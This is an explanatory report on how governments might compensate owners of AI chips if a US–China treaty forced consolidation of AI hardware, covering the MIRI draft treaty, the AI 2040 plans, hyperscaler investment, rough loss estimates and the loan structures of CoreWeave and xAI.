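# Compensating chip owners when AI hardware is consolidated by law

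## What consolidation would ask of chip owners

Consolidation is a proposed legal requirement that owners of AI chips place them in a limited number of declared, monitored facilities. No government has adopted it. The proposals come mainly from researchers who fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone knows how to control it. They want the United States and China to agree to prevent this. Most of the chips belong to private companies, which have spent very large sums on them. Compensation is what governments would pay those companies for their losses from consolidation.

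### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications in parallel, which make up most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Proposals usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Companies wire chips together into clusters so that many can work on one job, and house the clusters in data centers, which are buildings with heavy-duty power, cooling and network connections. People in the field call the resulting capacity "compute", and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says the current route to more powerful AI depends on amassing it.

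Owners use chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a long computation. Inference runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The proposals restrict training far more than inference, so an owner's losses depend heavily on which use the chips were meant for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues chose to control chips because frontier AI needs thousands of them and a few companies make nearly all of them. Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing unless they know where it is, and Scher and colleagues think tracking software would not be enough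 because an owner could decline to install it. Keeping chips in a few known places would also make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement.

### The draft agreement's terms

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body to oversee chips. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Article V, on consolidation, would require each government to ensure that every covered cluster is in a facility the government has declared to the technical body. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory.

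Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a university laboratory or a small company easily might, since three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because an owner below it could not practically complete a banned run. Sixteen H100s running well would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The researchers add that the technical body might have to lower the threshold, perhaps to eight, which means small owners could not count on staying exempt.

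Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find, inventory and consolidate all covered clusters. Appendix D of the same document conflicts with this deadline by having the authorities register the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest only in the second year. The commentary on Article V mentions a staged approach, but only as an alternative. An owner of 50 chips might therefore have either four months or two years to arrange a move or find a buyer.

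The draft would not nationalize chips. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, under their present owners, once they had tamper-proof equipment and better physical security. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them over a network. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on the same danger, argues in its notes on the article that this is no great burden, because cloud customers already work that way. The draft has no general rule for sites between the two sizes, except that chips must leave any building that cannot be made secure. Permission to stay in place would not be permanent, because the technical body could later require a government to consolidate its chips into fewer places.

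Owners would also lose much of their freedom to sell. Every transfer would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, with a presumption in favor of sales inside the coalition and against sales outside it. Article V also forbids splitting a cluster into lots below the size threshold to avoid these rules. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. The second-hand market would shrink, and the market for broken hardware would nearly disappear.

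### Four outcomes for an owner

Owners might have to move their chips, run them under restrictions where they are, switch them off, or see them destroyed, and their losses would differ widely among these outcomes. Each outcome follows from some part of the draft by Scher and colleagues, although they do not sort their provisions this way.

An owner whose chips are moved keeps them and can go on earning from permitted work. The losses are the room, power connection and cooling left behind, the cost of transport, and the income missed while the machines are out of service. The host facility would presumably charge rent. The draft does not settle who pays for any of this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving sites may first need to build more capacity, so some chips could spend a while in storage.

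**Restriction in place** is the most likely outcome for the largest owners, and the hardest to price. The owner would keep the building, the chips and the inference business but lose the most demanding use of the cluster. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the banned level of training in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A company that built such a site to train new models would be left running existing ones there. The technical body could also limit how fast chips communicate, how fast they compute and what numerical precision they use. Fast connections between chips are expensive, and training needs them far more than inference does, so the owner would have paid for capacity that no one may use.

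Some of the draft's other articles could reduce owners' losses. AI chips lose value quickly because better ones keep arriving. Article VIII restricts research into better chips, and Article VI allows the coalition to cap annual production. If demand for existing AI services held up, permitted chips might keep their value longer than chips do now. This is an inference, and demand could just as well fall once new models stopped appearing. A government calculating losses would have reason to subtract any such gains.

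If the technical body decided that it could not tell permitted from prohibited use, Article VII would require owners to power down their hardware, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. Owners would keep title to the chips but earn nothing from them, while still owing rent and loan payments. The article sets no time limit on the shutdown. Scher and colleagues expect robust monitoring features built into chips to take two to five years to develop, and they estimate that a chip lasts only a few years. Continuous on-site inspection could make that wait unnecessary. Without it, a temporary shutdown might outlast the hardware, leaving the owner with a nearly total loss.

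In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that merely running existing models posed little danger, which kept monitoring manageable. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and might become impossible, if AI advanced much further before an agreement. Models have become far more capable since then, so by the draft's reasoning, owners now face a greater risk that their chips will be idled.

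The draft does not call for destroying working chips in general. Scher and colleagues considered the idea but doubted that the added safety was worth the cost. Several articles could still lead to destruction in particular cases. The coalition's council could require a country that broke the rules to relinquish hardware. Other states could seize or sabotage clusters, or attack them as a last resort, to stop a project aimed at superintelligence. A country leaving the agreement would have to transfer its covered clusters to approved control or permanently disable them.

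In those cases, a company that had followed every rule could lose its entire cluster because the state where it operates cheated or withdrew. It could not recover even the scrap value, because salvage would be banned. None of these measures includes a provision for payment.

### What the draft offers in payment

No article of the agreement gives owners a right to payment or sets up a compensation fund. Under Article III, members of the governing council would finance a regular budget, but that money is for running the coalition. The agreement's obligations fall on states, and each would have to work out what it owed its own companies. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not estimate those costs.

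The commentary on Article V has only one sentence on the law, and it covers only the United States. It suggests that consolidation there might proceed under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme, because the clause is cited for governments that seize property, while the draft deliberately leaves chips in private ownership. The owner of a restricted or idled cluster would have to argue that the restriction was severe enough to count as a taking, and would be much less certain of payment.

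Appendix D has a paragraph headed "Storage and Compensation Programs", in which governments "may offer compensation" to people and organizations that come forward and consolidate their chips. Governments could buy chips outright and place them in monitored facilities, or let owners keep control of chips housed there. Incentives such as subsidized electricity could encourage owners to comply. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify their destruction and prevent their repair. The paragraph doesn't specify prices, a valuation method or a source of money.

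It is also fairly clear that the payments are meant to help domestic authorities round up chips, since Scher and colleagues rate each method by how much it would do so. The table below lists their ratings for compensation programs alongside a rough hardware cost, scaled up from their figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Chip cost at 2025 prices | Time to register | Usefulness of compensation programs |
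|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about $3.1 billion | Day 1 | not marked as useful |
| 10,000 | about $310 million | Day 1 | not marked as useful |
| 1,000 | about $31 million | Day 10 | somewhat useful |
| 100 | about $3.1 million | Day 100 | very useful |
| 16 | about $500,000 | Year 2 | very useful |

The pattern makes sense if the aim is to find chips. Nobody can hide a data center that draws as much power as a small city, so its owner doesn't need to be paid to report it. Someone with 40 chips in a back room could hide them, so payment is more useful there. (For international verification, the draft rates compensation programs as somewhat useful at every size in the table, since governments can share the inventory data the programs produce.) But payments meant to reveal chips bear no relation to what owners lose. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, whose owners have the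 most money at stake, yet the draft rates compensation as not useful for them.

The November draft gives chip owners one paragraph, though it also considers paying other people. It cites past programs that kept weapons scientists in well-paid civilian work, and it raises the possibility of financial rewards for whistleblowers. Perhaps one should not expect more on chip owners, since If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes an earlier form of the text as illustrative and as the work of people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

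### AI 2040 and its readers

The other detailed scheme of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario published on July 9, 2026, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to the company blog Timewell, its main options include Plan A, which the group recommends and in which a deal between the United States and China holds back superintelligence until 2040, and Plan S, an indefinite halt.

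Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains Plan A in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which each side's auditors can inspect. Companies continue to train and sell AI there, under a capability ceiling that rises over time. This is gentler on owners than the MIRI draft because large-scale training continues. But it may be harsher if relocation applies to the giant sites as well as the small ones, since the giant sites' owners could be left with very expensive empty buildings.

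Under the plan Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip buyers would register, submit to inspection and seek permission to resell. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, and that the chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, estimate that verification equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. These numbers are modest, but they cover only the cost of future compliance, not any fall in the value of chips and buildings that companies already own.

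Under Plan A, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them at any time, which could cost an owner far more than paperwork. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that each country could then wipe out the other's most valuable investments, and asks what procedure would settle a disagreement before that happened. Companies own most of these investments but would not be parties to the disagreement.

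The most direct remarks on compensation come from readers, whose figures are not based on calculations. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter proposed going further than Plan A by destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. They expected a huge stock market crash and expensive compensation for the companies, but doubted that the financial loss would be more than twice that under Plan A. A reply from the project's side called this a variant of Plan S, and plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Another participant disputed the factor of two, arguing that delaying economic growth by a century must cost investors much more than delaying it by ten years. The first commenter later guessed that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30–50% as large as under full dismantling.

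Another reader suggested that governments buy back existing chips and either destroy them or reassign them to other work, such as scientific simulation, and thought chipmakers would need significant payments before they cooperated. A commenter on the project's announcement suggested that the government might instead take over the AI companies if the danger is as great as it is in the scenario. The commenter cited the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations as legal grounds, but did not discuss a price.

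No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify what a chip owner would receive, who would pay, or which owners would qualify. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by a co-author of the MIRI draft, discusses compensation, but it refers to the bargain between states in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons kept access to nuclear power. The MIRI draft similarly offers governments the right to keep making and using chips under supervision.

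## How much has been invested and who holds it

Most of the investment in AI hardware comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies that build and own data centers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the accounts of four of them: Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their capital spending (money put into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and totaled over $515 billion for the first nine months. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's spending at nearly three times the level of two years ago. According to the International Energy Agency, as cited by Software Strategies Blog, five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing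 oil and natural gas.

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion on its cloud business, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses. The hyperscalers do not report what they spend on AI chips alone. Google comes closest, reporting that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% to data centers, which have lives of seven to 40 years.

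Servers contain much more than AI chips, so 65% is best treated as an upper limit on the chips' share of capital spending. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that purchases from Nvidia reached about 30% of capital spending at both Microsoft and Meta in 2024. AI chips probably account for between 30% and 65%. The split between chips and other spending matters for compensation because a building can outlast several generations of chips and may have other uses if the chips are removed.

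### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle) owned 71% of it, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

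Location matters as much as nationality, because each government would have to handle the chips on its own territory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If both countries consolidated their chips on the same terms, the American government would face far larger compensation claims than the Chinese government.

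The figure of 20 million includes all chips that makers have delivered, even those not yet installed. Allowing for the delay in installation, Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025. The 20 million also includes retired chips, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats this as a small error because most chips are so new.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating either trend to the end of September 2026 gives a stock of roughly 40 to 50 million.

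Legal ownership is more complicated than these shares suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally and warns against using its figures to judge companies' finances. Outside investors may own part of a cluster listed under a technology company, and a cluster that one company owns outright may be collateral for a loan. A compensation office would have to determine who owned what before paying anyone.

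### Where the loss would land

Chip makers hold few finished chips at any time, and Epoch AI leaves their unsold stock out of its totals. They would mostly lose future orders. Nvidia took in $89.0 billion from data centers in the quarter to July 26, 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog, and Epoch AI estimates that just over half of such revenue in the past year came from the four largest hyperscalers. At the end of September, Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, covering equipment, inventory and energy. A cap on chip production could cancel or postpone much of this. Chip makers might then have one of the weakest claims to payment despite one of the largest losses, because the government would have cost them orders rather than seized or shut down their chips.

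The hyperscalers own the most AI hardware. Until recently they could have absorbed a large loss from their own cash, but they now have less to spare. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The hyperscalers have also sold capacity they haven't yet delivered. Citi estimates their combined order backlog at $1.7 trillion, according to Software Strategies Blog.

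Many of the customers behind those orders are AI companies that own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's filing for its share sale shows roughly $400 billion of commitments tied to TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips.

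Some commitments of this kind are take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. A ban on large training runs could leave an AI company paying for capacity it no longer wanted, and a scheme that bought chips from their owners would not compensate that company.

Some companies are both customers and suppliers in the rental market for AI chips. Meta rents from Google and from CoreWeave, which is a neocloud, a smaller company that rents out AI chips often bought with borrowed money. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out again. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, reports that Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and that Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. If CoreWeave's chips were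 shut down, it is unclear whether this promise would cover capacity that nobody may legally use. If it does, Nvidia, which made the chips, would bear part of the loss.

Landlords would keep their buildings and would collect rent for as long as their tenants could pay. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta has guaranteed a minimum sale price if it leaves. Lenders to that project are relying on Meta as much as on the site. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the companies that had borrowed to build Hyperion and another Meta campus in Texas.

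Ordinary savers lend to these borrowers through pension and investment funds. Schmedders names CDPQ, which manages pension money in Canada, among CoreWeave's lenders, and a Fidelity mutual fund among the holders of its bonds. Funds run by the bond manager Pimco put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data center in 2025 and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one in April 2026, but had roughly halved both holdings by late October. Insurers' losses would probably come mainly from investments like these, since standard American commercial property policies exclude seizure or destruction by government order. All these investors would depend on loan terms, guarantees and bankruptcy law for a share of any payment to the legal owner.

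### A rough calculation for the four outcomes

No published estimate of these losses appears to exist. The estimate below applies each outcome to the world stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, the world stock cost about $1 trillion. If this spending was split the way Google's is, $650 billion went to servers and networking and $350 billion to buildings and power equipment. The hardware would then have cost $32,500 per H100-equivalent, close to the roughly $31,000 implied by Scher and colleagues' price for 16 H100s.

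**Illustrative losses on a stock that cost $1 trillion**

| Outcome for the whole stock | Assumptions | Servers and networking | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Hardware misses six months of a six-year life; transport costs 2% of its price; old sites keep half their value | $67 billion | $175 billion | $242 billion |
| Restricted in place | A quarter of capacity was for training now banned, and earns half as much on other work; monitoring equipment costs 1% of the total | $81 billion | $54 billion | $135 billion |
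| Switched off for three years | Hardware loses three of its six years; buildings lose three of 20 | $325 billion | $53 billion | $378 billion |
| Destroyed | No salvage; sites keep half their value | $650 billion | $175 billion | $825 billion |

On these assumptions, restriction in place costs about a sixth as much as destruction, because three-quarters of the capacity earns as much as before and the rest still earns something. The least certain assumption is that banned training takes up a quarter of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20–30% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. They use part of that for inference, but Google and Meta also train large models, so a quarter is only a reasonable guess. If the share were half, the loss would be about $260 billion, still less than a third of the cost of destruction.

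Moving all the hardware would cost more than restricting all of it, mainly because the buildings would be left behind. This supports the draft treaty's choice to let the largest sites stay in place. If only a tenth of the hardware had to move, the loss would be about $24 billion.

The estimated cost of a shutdown depends on how long it lasts, and the estimate is probably too low because hardware tends to earn most in its first years. Scher and colleagues expect chip-based monitoring to need up to five years, and a shutdown of that length would cost about $630 billion.

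These sums also omit almost a year of very heavy spending. Adding the $515 billion that the four hyperscalers spent through September 2026 would bring the total cost to around $1.5 trillion. Some of that money went on other things, but the figure leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and Chinese buyers. Under the same assumptions, every loss in the table would be about 50% larger.

### Why permitted chips could gain value

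Newer chips erode the value of older ones as performance per dollar improves, which Epoch AI's figures show doubling about every 2.5 years. If the rent on an existing chip halves over the same period, the chip earns about 2.9 times its starting annual rent over a six-year life (the integral of 2^(−t/2.5) from zero to six). If a treaty froze chip development and rents held steady, the same chip would earn six times its starting annual rent, about twice as much.

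That example ignores electricity and interest, and it assumes that demand will continue. There is some reason to think it would, since leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. A cap on production would also remove much of the large new supply that buyers now expect. A rise of about 15% in rents for permitted work would offset the entire loss in the table's second row.

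Rents could also fall, partly because capacity released from training would compete for inference work. If rents fell by 20%, the loss in that row would rise from $135 billion to $310 billion. In either case, an owner whose chips were switched off would not benefit from scarcity, so the industry as a whole could gain while particular companies suffered ruinous losses.

### Share prices and physical assets

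According to Schmedders, shares in the AI industry's suppliers lost $4.2 trillion in value between June and mid-November 2026. That is about four times the cost of all the hardware and buildings in the calculation above, and it happened without any treaty. Share prices move this much because they include the profit investors expect over many years, much of it from chips and models that do not exist yet.

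Compensation rarely covers such profits. It usually follows fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on for the property itself. That price includes some expected earnings, since a buyer pays for a chip according to what it should earn, but only a few years of rent on one machine. Nvidia's share price reflects investors' hopes for generations of future machines. Governments could therefore pay the full cost of every chip and still leave shareholders with most of their losses, which is one reason to doubt that paying for hardware would end the industry's opposition.

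### Losses that would happen anyway

Some of this investment already looks doubtful. Gartner, a market research firm, said on October 14, 2026, that over $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that owners would have to write down assets that will not earn back their recorded value. That money would not necessarily all be lost, and much of it has yet to be spent. Schmedders reports another Gartner figure, a gap of $4.9 trillion through 2030 between projected AI revenue and what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. This gap includes a return that owners hope for, so it does not measure lost assets. A treaty that stopped construction early might spare investors some of the potential losses.

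The risk of a glut makes compensation harder to set. If a cluster cost $1 billion but a glut would have cut its value to $400 million within three years, paying its owner $1 billion would turn a bad investment into a safe one at public expense. Paying fair market value is better, because the market price would already reflect the risk of a glut. The amount would still depend heavily on the valuation date, since a price set at the height of a boom would protect owners from a crash that was coming anyway. If a third of the value in the table were going to disappear regardless, the treaty would have caused about $550 billion of the $825 billion lost through destruction.

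In November 2026, according to Schmedders, the European Central Bank warned that AI borrowing is tying parts of the financial system together, so several investments could lose value at once if confidence faltered. Investors might then pull back, which would make new projects harder to finance.

Schmedders argues that a cut in large customers' spending plans could be enough to cause a credit crisis, even if none of them defaulted. The warning was not about treaties, but a consolidation law would force all the large customers to make such a cut at the same time. Markets would probably react as soon as a deal looked likely, before any chips had moved or owners had anything to claim compensation for.

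## CoreWeave's chip-backed loans and the position of lenders

A chip-backed loan is secured by AI chips and the contracts for renting them out. If the borrower stops paying, the lenders can take the chips. If a government consolidated these chips, at least two parties, the borrower and the lenders, would have a stake in them, and the lenders would usually have the first claim on any compensation.

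The neocloud CoreWeave is the easiest borrower to study because it files its loan agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *2025 Annual Report* puts its debt at $21.6 billion at year-end. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* that the debt grew by $25.9 billion in the next nine months, which brings it to about $47 billion.

### From customer contract to repayment

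CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on May 15, 2026, sets the terms of a loan of up to $3.1 billion. CoreWeave first signed contracts to rent computing capacity to customers, whose names it has redacted. It then transferred the contracts to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and carries its debt. The vehicle buys the servers and borrows 71.42% of what they cost to buy and install, plus fees. CoreWeave must provide the rest. The vehicle could draw the loan in installments until September 30, 2026, but only for servers that had reached a site with power and insurance in place.

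The lenders have a claim on almost everything the vehicle owns, including servers, bank accounts, customer contracts and data center leases. They also have a claim on its shares, so they could take over the whole vehicle and keep it operating. CoreWeave guarantees the debt.

Customers pay their rent into one of the vehicle's accounts. That money covers running costs such as electricity and insurance first, then interest and principal. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, the usual benchmark for dollar loans. CoreWeave can take what remains only if the vehicle is not in default and holds a reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's principal. The loan also has covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep until it has repaid. In CoreWeave's loans, these typically limit new borrowing, asset sales and mergers.

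Repayments run monthly from November 2026 to May 2031, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, so the lenders should be repaid before the hardware reaches the end of its expected life.

Under an older loan, from May 2024, CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion, though its annual report gives the limit as $7.6 billion. Schmedders says the lenders included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. Each quarter, the borrowing vehicle must repay enough to keep expected contract income at 1.4 times the remaining loan payments, or to keep the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost, whichever requires more. The balance fell from $5.0 billion at the end of 2025 to $2.8 billion at the end of September 2026. When debts shrink this fast, a delay of a year could change who receives most of a compensation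 payment.

### What the lenders rely on

Lenders seem to care more about the customer than about the chips, judging by the interest rates they charge. Cape Fear Advisors report an effective rate of 7% on a CoreWeave loan that relies on a Meta contract and has almost no guarantee from CoreWeave. Loans that CoreWeave guarantees cost between 9% and 15%. In early December 2026, the company was raising another $4.3 billion against a Meta contract at a yield of about 7.6%, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 16%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that investors placed orders for more than $8 billion of the new loan.

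The customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). A law that idled the chips would prevent delivery. Unless the contract made customers pay anyway, the lenders would lose the income and most of the chips' value at the same time.

CoreWeave also depends on a few customers, so a cutback by one could hurt several loans at once. Microsoft accounted for about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue, but that reliance is easing. At the end of that year, no customer accounted for more than 35% of CoreWeave's order backlog.

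In August 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced a loan of $2.6 billion for about five years, backed by customer contracts that average only three. Kirkland (2026), the law firm that advised the company, notes that contracts covered the full term of CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type. If the new loan were fully drawn and repaid in equal monthly amounts, about $1.2 billion would still be outstanding with 24 months to go. By then, many of the lenders would be relying on the rent that three-year-old chips could earn. A treaty could raise or lower that rent, so its details matter more to these lenders than to most.

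Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 gives lenders some protection against weak demand. CoreWeave disclosed the arrangement in September 2025 and put its initial value at $6.3 billion, which is small compared with CoreWeave's $47 billion of debt. Even if the promise covered capacity shut down by law, a treaty that capped chip production would reduce Nvidia's income just when CoreWeave's lenders needed its help.

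Nvidia has also attached conditions to a guarantee, announced in August 2026, of up to $105 billion for a campus that OpenAI plans to use in Ohio. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

### xAI's leases and a stalled loan in Indonesia

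The AI company xAI borrowed $5 billion in June 2025, at up to 12.5% interest. Its lenders gained the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that the lenders would want to take it over. At typical failure rates, about 50 chips would break every day, and the staff who know how to keep the cluster working might leave. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the lenders might also need the technical body's permission to transfer the chips to a new operator.

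For a second site, Colossus 2, investors set up an investment vehicle with about $7.5 billion of their own money and $12.5 billion of debt. It buys the chips and leases them to xAI for five years. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has since agreed to lease up to $51.3 billion of equipment. The investment firm Apollo manages the company that will own the chips. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost at the start, or about $7.7 billion if it leases the full amount, and the rest over 19 quarters at about 8.28% interest.

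Such leases change who would receive compensation. CoreWeave's vehicles own the chips they borrow against, so CoreWeave would keep whatever compensation the lenders do not claim. Under the SpaceX lease, a company that Apollo manages legally owns the chips. A government that paid only legal owners would pay that company, and SpaceX would have to use the lease to argue that it should get back part of its initial payment.

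A loan to Zankore, an Indonesian company, suggests how lenders react when a guarantee and the law are both uncertain. Five banks agreed to lend it $3.1 billion for Nvidia chips and planned to sell parts of the loan to other lenders by the end of October 2026. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had still not done so in December. Nvidia had promised to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold capacity for six years, but the parties had not settled the terms. The US had also introduced new export controls, and *英伟达31亿AI芯片贷款销售遇阻 背书仍未敲定* (中财网, 2026) reports that the lead banks now need a US license to continue.

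It isn't possible to tell how much each cause contributed to the delay. Zankore had not signed the final financial model either, and Asian banks had grown more cautious about AI debt in general. But investors were competing to lend against CoreWeave's Meta contract in the same week, so lenders had not abandoned chip-backed loans altogether. They seem to want to know exactly what a guarantee covers, and they would probably examine a promise of government compensation just as closely.

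### How a government order would affect a loan

If the government made CoreWeave move its chips, the lenders' claim on the hardware would normally survive the move. Their claim on the old site's lease would be worth much less, and customers might stop paying while the machines were in transit. Under reasonable assumptions about interest, the reserve in the May 2026 loan covers only about a month and a half of full payments. If a move took the hardware out of service for six months, as the previous section's calculation assumed, the vehicle would default unless CoreWeave or the lenders stepped in.

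Restrictions would affect lenders only if they cut a cluster's income deeply. A loan with expected income at 1.4 times its payments can lose about 29% of that income before the payments are at risk. A cluster used mostly for inference might therefore still earn enough to cover its loan payments, leaving the owner to bear the whole loss. If a cluster was built for training, it might lose half its income and the borrower might default. Customers might also demand lower prices. Under one of CoreWeave's loans, a change to a customer contract cannot reduce the scheduled repayments unless the lenders agree, so the difference would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from CoreWeave.

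Default entitles lenders to demand the whole debt at once. A cross-default clause makes default on one debt count as default on another. The May 2026 agreement seems to limit this risk. Its definition of "material indebtedness", the term such clauses usually depend on, covers debts above $35 million owed by the vehicle, its subsidiaries or its immediate owner, but not CoreWeave's other loans.

That separation would be less useful if a law affected every vehicle on the same day. CoreWeave guarantees most of its chip-backed loans, so lenders to several vehicles could demand money from it at the same time, in addition to the $11 billion of principal already due across the company in 2027. CoreWeave also manages the May 2026 vehicle under a services agreement, so a CoreWeave bankruptcy could disrupt that vehicle even if the vehicle's customers were still paying.

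If the government bought or seized the chips, the lenders would have a strong claim on the payment. The May 2026 agreement uses the term "casualty event" for anything that leaves equipment damaged, destroyed or "unfit for its intended use for any reason whatsoever". A shutdown order arguably qualifies. The resulting proceeds include condemnation awards, which a government pays when it takes property, but only once the money arrives. Under American commercial law, a lender's claim on collateral also generally extends to money paid for its loss or for interference with its use.

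These rules let lenders collect from a payment that someone else has agreed to make, but they don't oblige the government to pay. The agreement's definition of "change in law" includes new treaties, but loan agreements normally use that term to make the borrower cover lenders' own extra costs, such as those from stricter banking rules. The term would not protect the lenders against a fall in the value of the chips.

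### Armstrong v. United States

The leading American case on whether lenders have their own claim against the government is *Armstrong v. United States*, a 1960 Supreme Court decision. Rice Shipbuilding had agreed to build 11 boats for the Navy. When it defaulted, the government used its rights under the contract to take over the unfinished hulls and the materials. Rice's unpaid suppliers held liens on this property under Maine law. A lien is a legal claim on property that secures a debt, and theirs would have let them have the hulls sold to recover their money. They lost that option once the United States owned the boats, because a private creditor cannot enforce a lien on federal property without the government's consent.

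The Court ruled by six votes to three that the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers compensation. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Takings Clause prevents the government "from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public should share.

*Armstrong* would help lenders most if the government took title to the chips, because their position would then closely resemble that of Rice's suppliers. But the government would not have to pay twice, because a lien is worth no more than the property behind it. If a lender had a $500 million claim on chips worth $400 million, the lien would be worth at most $400 million, and that sum would come out of what the government paid for the chips.

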